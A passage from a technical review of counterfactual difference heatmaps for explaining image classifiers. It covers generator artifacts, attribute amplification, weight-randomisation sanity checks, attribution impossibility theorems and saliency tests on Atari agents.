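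|---|---|---|
| Undo one region in the counterfactual | Output returns to 0 | Output stays at 1 |
| Copy one changed region into the original | Output stays at 0 | Output rises to 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ for each region | ½ for each region |

If a model's output shifts only when two regions both change, undoing either change reverses the whole effect, so each looks responsible for all of it. If either change alone is enough to shift a model's output, undoing them one at a time has no effect, so both look irrelevant. Integrated gradients give these two models the same map, but swapping a single region between the images, in either direction, tells them apart.

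*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) identifies a general weakness of counterfactual methods for interpreting neural networks. When either of two causes is enough to produce an output, a test that removes one cause at a time can miss both. For example, suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid at the base of both lungs, and fluid on one side is enough for the classifier to return a positive result. Erasing the fluid on either side alone leaves the result positive, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores fluid.

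Growing the mask helps because a large enough mask includes both regions. But each mask contains the previous one, so the search tests only one order of adding pixels. Twenty regions can be combined in more than a million ways, and 100 thresholds give at most 100 of those combinations. The "minimal" mask is the best one found using a particular ranking of the pixels, and a smaller one may exist.

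Mueller also warns that dependence does not always carry through a chain. A changed region may alter a feature that can affect the output, yet have no effect on the output itself. For instance, a pixel change might raise a feature from 3 to 4 when the output depends only on whether the feature exceeds 2. A map of differences between internal activations can therefore highlight a change that doesn't affect the output. This is a reason to test the Grad-CAM version with swaps as well.

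A region's Shapley value, a principled measure of its share of the credit, is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the regions could be added. Calculating this exactly is too slow when there are many regions. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) approximates it by dimming one cell of the last convolutional layer's grid at a time, together with some of its surroundings, and recording how far the prediction falls. This measures the effect of removal only from the complete image. When either of two cells is enough to support the prediction, both get a value near zero, although the true Shapley value of each is one half.

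Their procedure partly makes up for this by working in rounds. It starts with an image the classifier got wrong, such as an albatross labelled as a frigatebird, and finds the cell that contributes most to the mistake. It replaces that cell with one from a set of 20 correctly classified images, favouring cells that are similar and that raise the probability of the right class. It then recalculates every contribution, which can reveal evidence that a duplicate had concealed before it was replaced. The process repeats until the prediction is correct, for up to 100 rounds.

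The final maps are also weighted differences, since Zhang and colleagues multiply each cell's change by its estimated contribution. The method needs no generator, so there are no needless edits to filter out. But the hybrid exists only as a grid of activations in the network's last convolutional layer, so the investigator can't look at it, and there may be no real photograph that would produce the same combination.

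## Changes that come from the generator and not from the explained model

A generator often changes parts of an image that don't affect the explained model's output. These changes can come from the generator's training images, from the way researchers trained or steered it, or from chance. Researchers can filter them out by weighting the changes or testing hybrid images. Neither method shows what the generator failed to draw, or whether a different edit would have worked as well.

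| Failure | Usual cause | Appearance on the heatmap | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated attributes change together | Correlated training images, or training that strengthens every attribute | Broad changes away from the expected region | Measure the other attributes before and after |
| One standard edit | The generator ignores most of the input | Nearly the same map for every image | Compare the maps of many images |
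| Small details lost or invented | Limited capacity, or guidance that is too strong | Small, sharp bright spots | Ask for no change, or reverse the edit |
| Random variation | Random noise in the generator | Patches that move between runs | Repeat with other random seeds |
| One answer out of several | The search stops at one solution | A single clean region | Search for counterfactuals that differ |
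| A cue the generator cannot draw | Poor copying of fine detail | Darkness where the model looks | Try a second generator |

### Attributes that change together

Generators learn which features occur together in their training images, even if the features are unrelated. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by training autoencoders to change a coloured handwritten digit but keep its colour. When the training colours were random, one autoencoder's edited digits were off in colour by 1.3% of the scale. The error rose to 10.4% when each digit had its own typical colour, then fell to 2.7% when 1% of those digits were given a random colour. A few counterexamples can therefore greatly reduce this error, but an auditor rarely knows which ones are missing.

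Attributes can also change together for reasons other than the training data. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) studied a generator that redraws a chest X-ray to change the patient's sex, race or effusion status. They assumed these three attributes were independent. They ran the edited X-rays through predictors trained on real ones and measured how well the predictors separated the groups. The table gives this as an AUC, where 100% is perfect separation.

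| Requested change | Attribute that should stay the same | Real X-rays | Edited, hard labels | Edited, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Effusion | 94.2% | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Race | Effusion | 94.2% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| Sex | Race | 93.8% | 97.1% | 93.3% |
| Effusion | Race | 93.8% | 97.3% | 93.8% |

With hard labels, changing the patient's sex made effusions easier to detect than they are in real X-rays, because healthy patients looked healthier and sick patients looked sicker. Xia and colleagues call this *attribute amplification*, and they trace it to the last stage of training, which rewards the generator when the predictors recognise every attribute in the edited image. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion that the predictor scores at 0.65. Even if the user asks only for a different race, a hard label of 1 pushes the generator to make the effusion more obvious. A soft label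 keeps the original score of 0.65 as the target, so it doesn't push the generator to exaggerate the effusion.

The difference images also changed, and were stronger and covered more of the chest with hard labels but were more local with soft labels. Skipping this stage of training is not a good solution, because the generator then tends not to make the requested changes. Without this stage, the AUC for effusion was only 70.6% after the generator had supposedly changed the effusion status.

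Diffusion models can amplify attributes without any such training stage. Many of them use *classifier-free guidance*, in which the network predicts the noise in an image twice, once with a description $c$ of the desired attributes and once without it. The two predictions combine as

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \omega\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big).$$

A guidance weight $\omega$ above 1 exaggerates the effect of the whole description, including the attributes that should stay the same. In an example from *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), strong guidance meant to make a face smile also made the person look older and added glasses.

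Their remedy gives each group of attributes its own weight, so the requested attribute can have a high weight and the rest low weights. When they changed the patient's sex on chest X-rays, the AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same rose by 10.7 points with a single weight and by 0.6 points with separate weights. With the soft labels from 2024, it still rose by 5.7 points, which is less encouraging than the earlier results, though the two papers use different baselines.

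Measuring the other attributes is a good check, but it covers only labelled attributes and depends on how accurate the predictors are. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their digit recogniser mostly on digits with typical colours, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%.

### One edit for every image

A generator may find a single edit that flips the explained model's output on almost any image. Each heatmap could look convincing by itself, and an auditor would notice that the edit is the same only after seeing several.

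It is tempting to look for this by measuring whether the counterfactuals resemble each other more than the originals did. That test misses the simplest case. If the generator adds the same pattern $e$ to every image, then for any two images

$$(x_i + e) - (x_j + e) = x_i - x_j,$$

and the distance between them does not change at all. Distances shrink when the generator pulls every image towards a common picture $m$. If $x' = (1-k)x + km$, they shrink by a factor of $1-k$. To find a repeated pattern, the auditor has to compare the signed difference maps instead of the images.

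An edit that recurs across images can come from the generator or from the classifier. If a classifier relies on a text marker that always appears in the top left corner, a correct counterfactual will change that corner every time. Running the same search on a different classifier, or on a copy with random weights, helps to tell the two explanations apart. A pattern that appears regardless of what the classifier computes probably comes from the generator.

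### Details that disappear or appear

Generators can add details as well as lose small ones such as pacemakers. Xia and colleagues used a guided diffusion model to change the density of the breast tissue on a mammogram, and the edited image showed more of the circular markers that sometimes appear on the skin. On a difference heatmap, each new marker would be a small bright ring. An auditor could easily mistake the rings for evidence that a density classifier uses the markers as a shortcut, when the guidance added them.

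Two simple requests can expose such errors. Write $F(x, a, a')$ for the generator's edit of image $x$ from attributes $a$ to attributes $a'$. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines the error when nothing should change, and the error after changing the attributes and then changing them back:

$$\text{Comp} = \|x - F(x,a,a)\|_1, \qquad \text{Rev} = \|x - F\big(F(x,a,a'),a',a\big)\|_1 .$$

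Asking the generator for no change measures its reconstruction error. With a guided diffusion model, this test should use the same guidance weight as the real edit, because the copy may be almost perfect at a weight of 1, while a higher weight may exaggerate attributes even though the description is unchanged. Reversing the edit helped with the mammogram because the extra markers were still visible afterwards.

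Monteiro and colleagues ran the autoencoder repeatedly with no change requested, feeding each copy back in as the next input. The error relative to the original was 6.0 after one copy and 17.4 after ten. A random drawing of the same digit in the same colour had an error of 19.0, so the tenth copy kept almost nothing of the original except its digit and colour.

A generator that always returns the original image gets a perfect score on both tests, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, so passing them does not make a generator useful. In practice, copying the original accurately also conflicts with making the requested change. On celebrity faces, one setting of Monteiro and colleagues' generator had a copying error of only 3.7, but its changes to smiles scored 0.85 on a measure of success from 0 to 1. Another setting raised the score to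 0.93 but also raised the copying error to 20.9.

### Different runs and different answers

DiME and FiRe both start from random noise, so their results vary from run to run, and a single heatmap from either needs caution. Repeating the search shows which changes are stable. The table gives the change in grey level at two pixels over four imaginary runs.

| Pixel | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average change | Average absolute change |
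|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | +20 | −15 | +5 | −10 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Mouth | +20 | +18 | +22 | +20 | 20 | 20 |

Averaging the signed changes removes the random variation in the hair. Averaging four ordinary heatmaps instead leaves the hair with more than half as much colour as the mouth, because these heatmaps omit the sign of each change.

Many GAN methods give the same result every time once trained, so repeating the search adds no evidence. The auditor has to retrain the generator from a different random start. Even then, agreement between runs shows only that the result is stable, because a generator that has learned to pair smiles with glasses may add glasses every time.

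Averages can also hide a finding. Suppose half the runs flip a smile classifier by opening the mouth and the other half by removing sunglasses. Either change is enough, but the average map shows both regions at half strength, which suggests that the classifier needs a bit of each. The disagreement between the runs is information about the classifier, so the auditor should keep the separate maps.

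Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, search for different answers deliberately. Their method, DiVE, looks for several changes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ to the latent representation at once. Each has to flip the classifier's output and keep the image close to the original, and a further penalty discourages them from pointing in similar directions:

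$$L_{\text{div}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{\epsilon_i^T\epsilon_j}{\|\epsilon_i\|\,\|\epsilon_j\|}\right)^2}.$$

The penalty is zero when all the changes are at right angles to each other. In one example, DiVE started from a photograph of a bald man and produced four counterfactuals, all of which changed the classifier's answer. The man was still bald in two of them, so the classifier had reacted to something else. If a method had stopped after producing one of the two in which he was no longer bald, the classifier would have appeared to work as intended.

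Rodríguez and colleagues call a counterfactual trivial if it only changes the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. To avoid trivial counterfactuals, one version of DiVE estimates which latent numbers affect the classifier most, groups those that act together, and confines each counterfactual to one group. The team tested the methods on a classifier of young and old faces, using a separate network to judge whether the person's apparent age had changed. Only 5% of the counterfactuals from Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier GAN method by Singla and co-workers, were non-trivial, compared with 44% for basic DiVE and 51% for the version with groups.

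These unexpected counterfactuals help find weaknesses, but they don't reliably show what the classifier normally uses, because the search has steered away from the most influential features. Latent directions at right angles to each other can also produce much the same visible change, since several latent numbers may affect the smile. Finding many counterfactuals doesn't prove that there are no others, and Rodríguez and colleagues concede that showing one per group may leave out important explanations.

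### Cues the generator cannot draw

A detail that the generator cannot reproduce, such as a small text marker, can stay dark on the heatmap even if the explained model relies on it. Fang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, observe that GANs often reproduce rich textures badly, so GAN counterfactuals change only some of the features in a complex image. This is a serious limitation for the CT scans of scarred lungs they study, where texture may matter for the prognosis. They require that when a generator is set to make no change, its output looks like the original and gets a similar score from the explained model.

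*DiffExplainer*'s own generator, a diffusion autoencoder, copies these scans better, but the method introduces a new source of error. The direction of the edit comes from a small student network trained to imitate the explained model. Their outputs matched on about 96% of the test cases, but two networks can produce the same output while responding to different features. Fang and colleagues therefore run the explained model on the finished counterfactuals to check whether its score moved in the intended direction.

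Trying a second generator is another way to look for missing cues. Rodríguez and colleagues compared three generators on two smile classifiers. They trained one classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not, so it confused smiling with being male, and the other on ordinary data. The table shows how often the counterfactual changed the person's apparent gender. The last row shows the gender bias that Rodríguez and colleagues measured in the classifiers themselves. xGEM+ is an autoencoder method.

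| Generator | Biased, adding a smile | Unbiased, adding a smile | Biased, removing a smile | Unbiased, removing a smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| xGEM+ | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| DiVE | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Measured bias | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

All three methods changed gender more often for the biased classifier, so they detected the bias, but they greatly understated it. When adding a smile, even xGEM+ kept the gender the same in 71% of cases. The generators can all produce both men and women, so the searches probably stopped once a change to the mouth was enough to change the classifier's prediction.

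The results for removing a smile show that the second-generator check can mislead. The three methods agree closely, at 0.33 to 0.36, but all are about half the measured value. An auditor without the last row would have taken the agreement as confirmation. Comparing two classifiers is more informative than comparing generators alone. When adding a smile, xGEM+ appears best at finding the bias, but it also changed gender more often than the other methods for the unbiased classifier, so some of its apparent success comes from the generator.

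### An edit without a generator

Kelly and colleagues object to explaining one opaque network with another, so their September 2026 method uses no generator. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that an encoder trained separately from the classifier may introduce its own bias. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) avoids generating images, partly because of visual artifacts and failed generations.

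Kelly and colleagues' alternative uses a tool called ReX, which finds a small set of pixels that is enough for the classifier's answer. ReX divides an image into four parts, covers every combination of them with a blank value, and records which combinations preserve the answer. It then subdivides the parts that matter, and repeats the process from many random starting divisions to rank the pixels. Starting from the top of the ranking, ReX adds pixels to a blank background until the classifier gives the same answer. Kelly and colleagues call the result a *sufficient explanation*. A *complete explanation* must also be necessary, meaning that the answer changes when ReX covers those pixels in the full image.

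Kelly and colleagues run ReX in advance on a collection of images that the classifier calls positive. To edit a negative image, their algorithm takes these steps:

1. Find the positive image closest to it, measured by L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences).
2. List the distinct pixel values in that neighbour's explanation, in order of size.
3. Place a small rectangle on the negative image, centred where the neighbour's explanation was. A user can choose a different place.
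4. Move each pixel in the rectangle slightly towards the closest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. Repeat with larger shifts until the answer becomes positive or the image is too far from the original. If that fails, start again with a larger rectangle.
6. Smooth the edges of the rectangle.

For example, if a pixel has the value 90 and the neighbour's explanation contains 140, 150 and 165, the pixel moves towards 140 first. The same inputs always give the same result, and there is no extra model to train. As printed, the algorithm does not run the classifier again after smoothing, so an auditor should do so before trusting the final image.

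The list of values doesn't include their positions, so the method transfers shades of grey from the neighbour's tumour but not its shape or texture. If a classifier recognises tumours by a sharp outline, the rectangle's own edges may flip the answer.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a brain-tumour classifier and a skin-cancer classifier. They used every test image that the classifier had labelled negative, including false negatives, for a total of 560 MRI slices and 277 skin images. They compared the method with GANterfactual and with MoPaDi, a diffusion method, both trained with default settings. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it changed the classifier's prediction and stayed within a distance limit.

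The paper uses several distances. LPIPS compares the two images' features inside a trained network and agrees fairly well with human judgments of similarity. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images, so the paper plots $1-\text{SSIM}$ as the distance. The version based on complete explanations did best at short distances. It succeeded on 85% of the brain images at a limit of 0.25 on LPIPS or 0.2 on the SSIM distance, and on 67% of the skin images at limits of 0.48 and 0.21. With looser limits, both generators overtook it on the skin images, as did a crude method that pastes in the neighbour's complete explanation, often replacing the whole lesion.

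The GAN did badly on brain images. Every counterfactual it made was further from its original, by L1 or L2 distance, than 99% of pairs of images in the dataset are from each other. Such a complete failure may be due more to how this GAN was trained than to GANs in general.

The GAN's outputs also resembled each other more than the original images did, in both datasets. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned to turn every image into much the same counterfactual. Blurring could have a similar effect, because images that lose their fine detail become more alike even if the edits differ. Measuring the distances between the GAN's unedited copies would help to separate these explanations. The diffusion method's outputs were also more alike than the originals on skin images, but they were further apart on brain images. The methods without a generator kept the original distances,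 as expected, because they leave most of each image unchanged.

### Problems with the alternative

In this method, the neighbour's explanation or the user fixes the rectangle to be edited before the search begins. The heatmap is bright inside that rectangle and dark everywhere else, so it doesn't show which parts of the image the classifier relies on. If the neighbour has a tumour on the left, the edit goes on the left, even if a smaller change on the right would also have worked. Using the second-closest neighbour might produce a quite different map. The method is better suited to testing a particular place, such as whether a change in one part of the brain is enough to alter the classifier's output. To map the classifier's sensitivity, an auditor could move the rectangle across the image and record the smallest successful change at each position.

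The search favored counterfactuals close to the original image, and the evaluation also scored closeness. The algorithm starts with the smallest rectangle and the smallest shift and stops at the first success, so we should expect small edits. GANterfactual and MoPaDi redraw the whole image, so their distances from the original include copying errors as well as the edit. Kelly and colleagues searched with L2 distance but also reported three other measures, which makes the result less circular. A harder test would compare the algorithm with a recent diffusion method that uses a mask, such as MaskDiME or FiRe, since these also leave most of the image unchanged.

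The most serious difficulty is that the edited images may be unlike anything the classifier will ever see. A grey rectangle in healthy brain tissue could flip the answer because the classifier learned to detect tumours by their brightness, or because its training images contained no grey rectangles. Trying many rectangles and shifts makes an accidental flip more likely. ReX has a related weakness, since it tests which pixels are sufficient by running the classifier on images that are mostly blank. Kelly and colleagues are right that a meaningless edit which produces a diagnosis is worth knowing about, but a classifier with that weakness might never make the mistake on a real patient.

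### The case for realism

Researchers who use diffusion models have made this objection for years, usually about adversarial examples. Oueslati and colleagues want the counterfactual to look realistic because otherwise the search exploits flaws in the classifier. The generator's influence, which Kelly and colleagues regard as contamination, keeps the edited image among those on which the classifier's behaviour matters.

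This argument is strong when the aim is to understand a model's decisions on ordinary images, but weaker when realism becomes the main goal. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) remove the classifier altogether. They separate what healthy and diseased images have in common from what is specific to each group, and make a counterfactual by swapping only the specific part. They consider it an advantage that the result is less sensitive to the classifier's shortcuts and badly calibrated scores. But an auditor needs to find those flaws, and this method, like VA-GAN, would produce the same heatmap for every classifier.

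Much of the disagreement is about what question a counterfactual should answer. The closest edit, however odd, shows how little it takes to make a classifier report a tumour, but finding out what the classifier uses in everyday practice requires realistic edits and the checks for what the generator added or left out. Real images can sometimes show whether an odd edit matters in practice. If brightening a small patch makes the classifier report a tumour, an auditor can collect scans of patients without tumours that have a bright patch there, from a scanner fault or an old injury, and count how often the classifier reports a tumour.

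## What failed tests of saliency maps imply for difference heatmaps

Researchers have been testing saliency maps since at least 2017, and many have failed. Some maps look almost the same after the model has lost everything it learned, while others change even though the model's behaviour is identical. Difference heatmaps avoid some of these failures and share others, depending mostly on how the counterfactual was made.

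### Randomising the model's weights

A map that explains a model should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps do this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers in steps, from the output layer back towards the input, and redrawing the maps after each step. The process took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The paper also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

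Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through the network, barely changed at any step. In one example, the guided backpropagation map of a child's X-ray looked almost the same whether the network had been trained to estimate age from the bones or had completely random weights.

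With integrated gradients, the outline of a photographed bird was still visible in the map after several steps of randomization. The rank correlation with the original map, which compares the order of the pixels by value, stayed high for absolute values but dropped to zero for signed values almost as soon as the top layers were random. The weights had affected which pixels counted for or against the class, but most of the visible shape came from the photograph itself, because the method multiplies the image by the slopes.

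Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but their integrated-gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit. An analyst could easily have accepted these maps as explanations. Some saliency maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

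The result depends partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. If a photograph contains a single large object, a map may stay the same for a random network because there is little else to highlight.

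### Running the test on a difference heatmap

VA-GAN makes its map without consulting a classifier, so randomising a classifier's weights cannot change the map at all.

When a classifier guides the search, changing its weights should change the heatmap, but the generator may keep it much the same. In latent shift, the edit is roughly the classifier's pixel gradient multiplied by $JJ^T$, which depends only on the decoder. For example, $JJ^T$ might amplify changes to the size of the heart by 10 and changes to a text marker by 1.

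| Classifier | Gradient (heart, marker) | Edit (heart, marker) | Heatmap scaled to its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3, 1 | 30, 1 | 1, 0.03 |
| Random | −1, 3 | −10, 3 | 1, 0.3 |

The random classifier is three times as sensitive to the marker as to the heart, but the heart is still the brightest area on its heatmap. The edit has also reversed direction, so the heart grows for the random classifier but shrank for the trained one. An absolute difference does not show this reversal, so the test should compare signed maps, as the results for integrated gradients also suggest.

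A weighted difference will look stable whatever the classifier has learned if an auditor keeps the same two images and only recalculates the gradients. If the edit changes 10% of the pixels, for example, the other 90% are zero in both weighted maps. These shared zeros alone give the absolute maps a rank correlation of 0.996, even if their values inside the edited area are unrelated. With random signs, the correlation of the signed maps would be about zero. The auditor should generate a new counterfactual for the random classifier and compare only the pixels that changed in either counterfactual.

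This can be difficult in practice, because a classifier with random weights may give nearly the same output for every image, so the search may never reach its target. The auditor could compare edits of equal size instead of edits that change the output equally. The auditor could also use a classifier trained on shuffled labels, which makes confident predictions, although a tiny adversarial change may flip them.

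The test is slower for methods that train the generator with the classifier's help, such as the GAN of Singla and colleagues, because a fair test requires training a second generator with the randomised classifier. Once trained, that generator uses the classifier only to set its target output. Randomising the classifier afterwards could change the target, but the generator would keep what it had learned from the original classifier.

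The auditor also needs to know how much the heatmap varies by chance. Suppose two runs of a diffusion method on the same trained classifier give signed heatmaps with a correlation of 0.60, and a run on the trained classifier and a run on a random one give heatmaps with a correlation of 0.58. Switching to the random classifier changes the heatmap a lot, but hardly more than rerunning the method on the trained classifier does. Using the same random noise for both classifiers makes the comparison more sensitive.

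Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, which is also true of a speckled gradient map. A difference heatmap can pass because of its mask alone. MaskDiME and FiRe use the classifier's gradient to choose where to edit, so randomizing the classifier's weights would probably move the bright area, even if the generator drew the same things inside the mask.

A more informative test would compare two classifiers trained for different tasks. An auditor could take an X-ray with both an effusion and an enlarged heart, and use the same generator to make one counterfactual for an effusion classifier and another for an enlarged-heart classifier. If both heatmaps highlight the heart, either the effusion classifier relies on the heart or hearts are easier for the generator to change. Copying the original heart back into the effusion counterfactual would help distinguish these explanations.

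### DiffCAM and the final layer

A related contrastive map partly fails the weight-randomisation test, although its developers report that it passes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, compare an image with a group of reference images inside the network. They average each of the last convolutional layer's activation grids $A^k$ to get a list of features $z$ for the image, and do the same for the reference images, whose average is $\hat\mu$. The weights and the map are

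$$w = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu), \qquad M = \sum_k w_k A^k.$$

The matrix $S_v$ measures how the features vary within the reference group, so the map gives less weight to differences in features that vary widely within that group. To explain why an image is a 9 and not a 0, the reference group would be images of 0. The map shows where the image's features distinguish it from that group.

Neither formula includes the classifier's final layer, which turns the features into class scores. When the team randomised this layer in a ResNet-50, the map did not change. Randomising the deep convolutional layers, which produce the features, changed it considerably. *DiffCAM*'s supplement attributes the first result to the method's use of deep features, and concludes from both results that the map is "closely tied to the model's behavior".

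That conclusion is too strong, because the final layer determines how the features affect the output. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a student who failed a language test. The student writes as well as the average student who passed but reads much worse. A classifier may give more weight to writing, but DiffCAM would attribute the failure mainly to reading, because that is where the student differs from those who passed. If the final layer were replaced with one that ignores reading and the student still failed, reading could not be the reason, but DiffCAM would still attribute the failure mainly to it.

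The map shows how an image differs from others in terms of the network's features, which is useful for networks without a classification layer. Li and colleagues apply it to two such networks, MoCo-v3 and DINO. The map depends on the model more than a VA-GAN map does, since a different network would have different features. But two classifiers with the same features and opposite final layers would produce the same map for the same reference images.

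### Adding a constant to the input

A model can also stay the same while its saliency map changes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Its weights were the same, but they adjusted the constants $b$ added in the first layer to cancel the shift $m$:

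$$w^T(x+m) + (b - w^Tm) = w^Tx + b.$$

The two networks gave identical outputs for every digit and had identical gradients, so their gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps also matched. Their input-times-gradient maps differed because this method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which had been shifted. Integrated gradients also differed with an all-zero baseline, but matched with a black baseline that shifted along with the images. That fix failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard instead of a uniform shift. The checkerboard appeared in the saliency map, although the network's output had not changed.

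Subtraction avoids this failure, because a constant added to both images disappears:

$$(x' + m) - (x + m) = x' - x.$$

This holds for a checkerboard shift as well as a uniform one. The weighted difference is also stable because the gradients are the same. The counterfactual search should find the same edit too, if its distance depends only on the difference between the images and the generator uses the same shift. A generator trained on values from 0 to 1 would fail if it received values from −1 to 0 without conversion.

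Rescaling the input causes more trouble. Suppose two pixels each change by 10, and the model's weights for them are 2 and 1. Multiplying the first pixel's values by 3 and dividing its weight by 3 leaves the model's outputs the same. But the changes are now 30 and 10, so the first pixel looks three times as bright as the second in a plain difference heatmap. The changes multiplied by their weights are still 20 and 10. A gradient map changes in the opposite direction, from 2 and 1 to two-thirds and 1. Software causes a similar distortion when it scales the red, green and blue channels by different amounts before passing them to the model, so the heatmap should use the original pixel values.

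### Impossibility theorems for attribution methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used methods cannot reliably show how a model responds to changes near an image. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. A method is complete if the values $\Phi_j$ it gives to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

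$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the same value it would give if that feature's function were the whole model.

The theorems assume that a feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood under study. They also assume that the models considered are flexible enough to behave in many different ways outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods explain linear models correctly.

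The problem arises in a model with one feature, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. The model outputs 0 at the baseline.

| Output between baseline and image | Attribution | Effect of a slight increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1.5 halfway, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises to 1 halfway, then stays there | 1 | None |
| Falls to −1 halfway, then rises to 0 | 0 | Output rises |

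The first three models have the same attribution but respond differently to a slight increase. The last has zero attribution even though its output is changing steeply.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test, for example of whether a model responds to a feature or ignores it. They measure how often the user is right about each kind of model in the worst case. Someone who answered "responds" 30% of the time without looking at the attribution would be right about 30% of the models that respond and 70% of those that do not. The two rates add up to 100% however often that person answers "responds", and no way of reading a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to do better.

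A worst case may be rare among trained networks, so the theorems alone don't show that the methods usually fail. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in calculations with simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

The theorems apply to integrated gradients that use a counterfactual as the baseline, at least for pixels that changed substantially. An attribution of 1 doesn't show that making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the score, but a counterfactual is meant to explain a larger change. In the first three rows of the table, moving from the image to the baseline lowers the output by exactly 1, which matches the attribution. When many pixels change, the attributions still sum to the exact change in output, but how that change is divided among the pixels depends on the path between the images.

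The only reason the theorems don't apply to a plain difference heatmap is that its values add up to the change in the image rather than the change in the model's output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. Methods that produce a series of counterfactuals make this easy. If an effusion fades over ten images, running the model on each one shows whether its score falls gradually or drops suddenly when the fluid's edge disappears.

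### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Researchers have used saliency maps to make claims about the strategies of game-playing agents, but they have rarely tested those claims. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked through 90 papers and found 46 cases where researchers used saliency maps as evidence for a claim about an agent. In only three did the researchers run additional experiments. Some of the claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

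Atrey and colleagues tested three such interpretations using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. But when the team moved the bricks sideways, the bright area did not simply follow the tunnel, and its brightness depended on the tunnel's position, so the agent had not learned a general rule of aiming at tunnels.

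In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. The team froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, mostly because it died earlier, so the agent did respond to the score, as the map suggested. But the score's brightness varied over time in almost the same way under all four changes. Its correlation with the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so it did not help predict what would happen when the score was changed.

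In the third test, the team checked their impression from watching the maps that enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their brightness, so the team had mostly imagined the pattern.

A difference heatmap can lead to the same mistakes. If the counterfactual frame closes the tunnel and the agent moves left instead of right, the pair shows how the agent responds to these two pictures, but it is not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The generator may also have moved the ball slightly. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention *fat-hand* when it accidentally changes something else that matters, as a large hand might press two keys at once.

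The counterfactual does suggest a more specific experiment than a saliency map would. An investigator can close the tunnel in the game, leave the ball and paddle alone, and see whether the agent makes the same move. Repeating this with tunnels in other places would test the general claim. Changing the game directly also avoids frames that could never occur in play, which a generator may draw because it edits the picture rather than the objects' positions.

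### Shortcuts the reader does not suspect

People often use saliency maps to look for shortcuts, but most demonstrations start with a shortcut that the researcher already knows about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether the maps help users find shortcuts they don't know about. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of the training images. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class. For normal networks, this share had to be below 10%.

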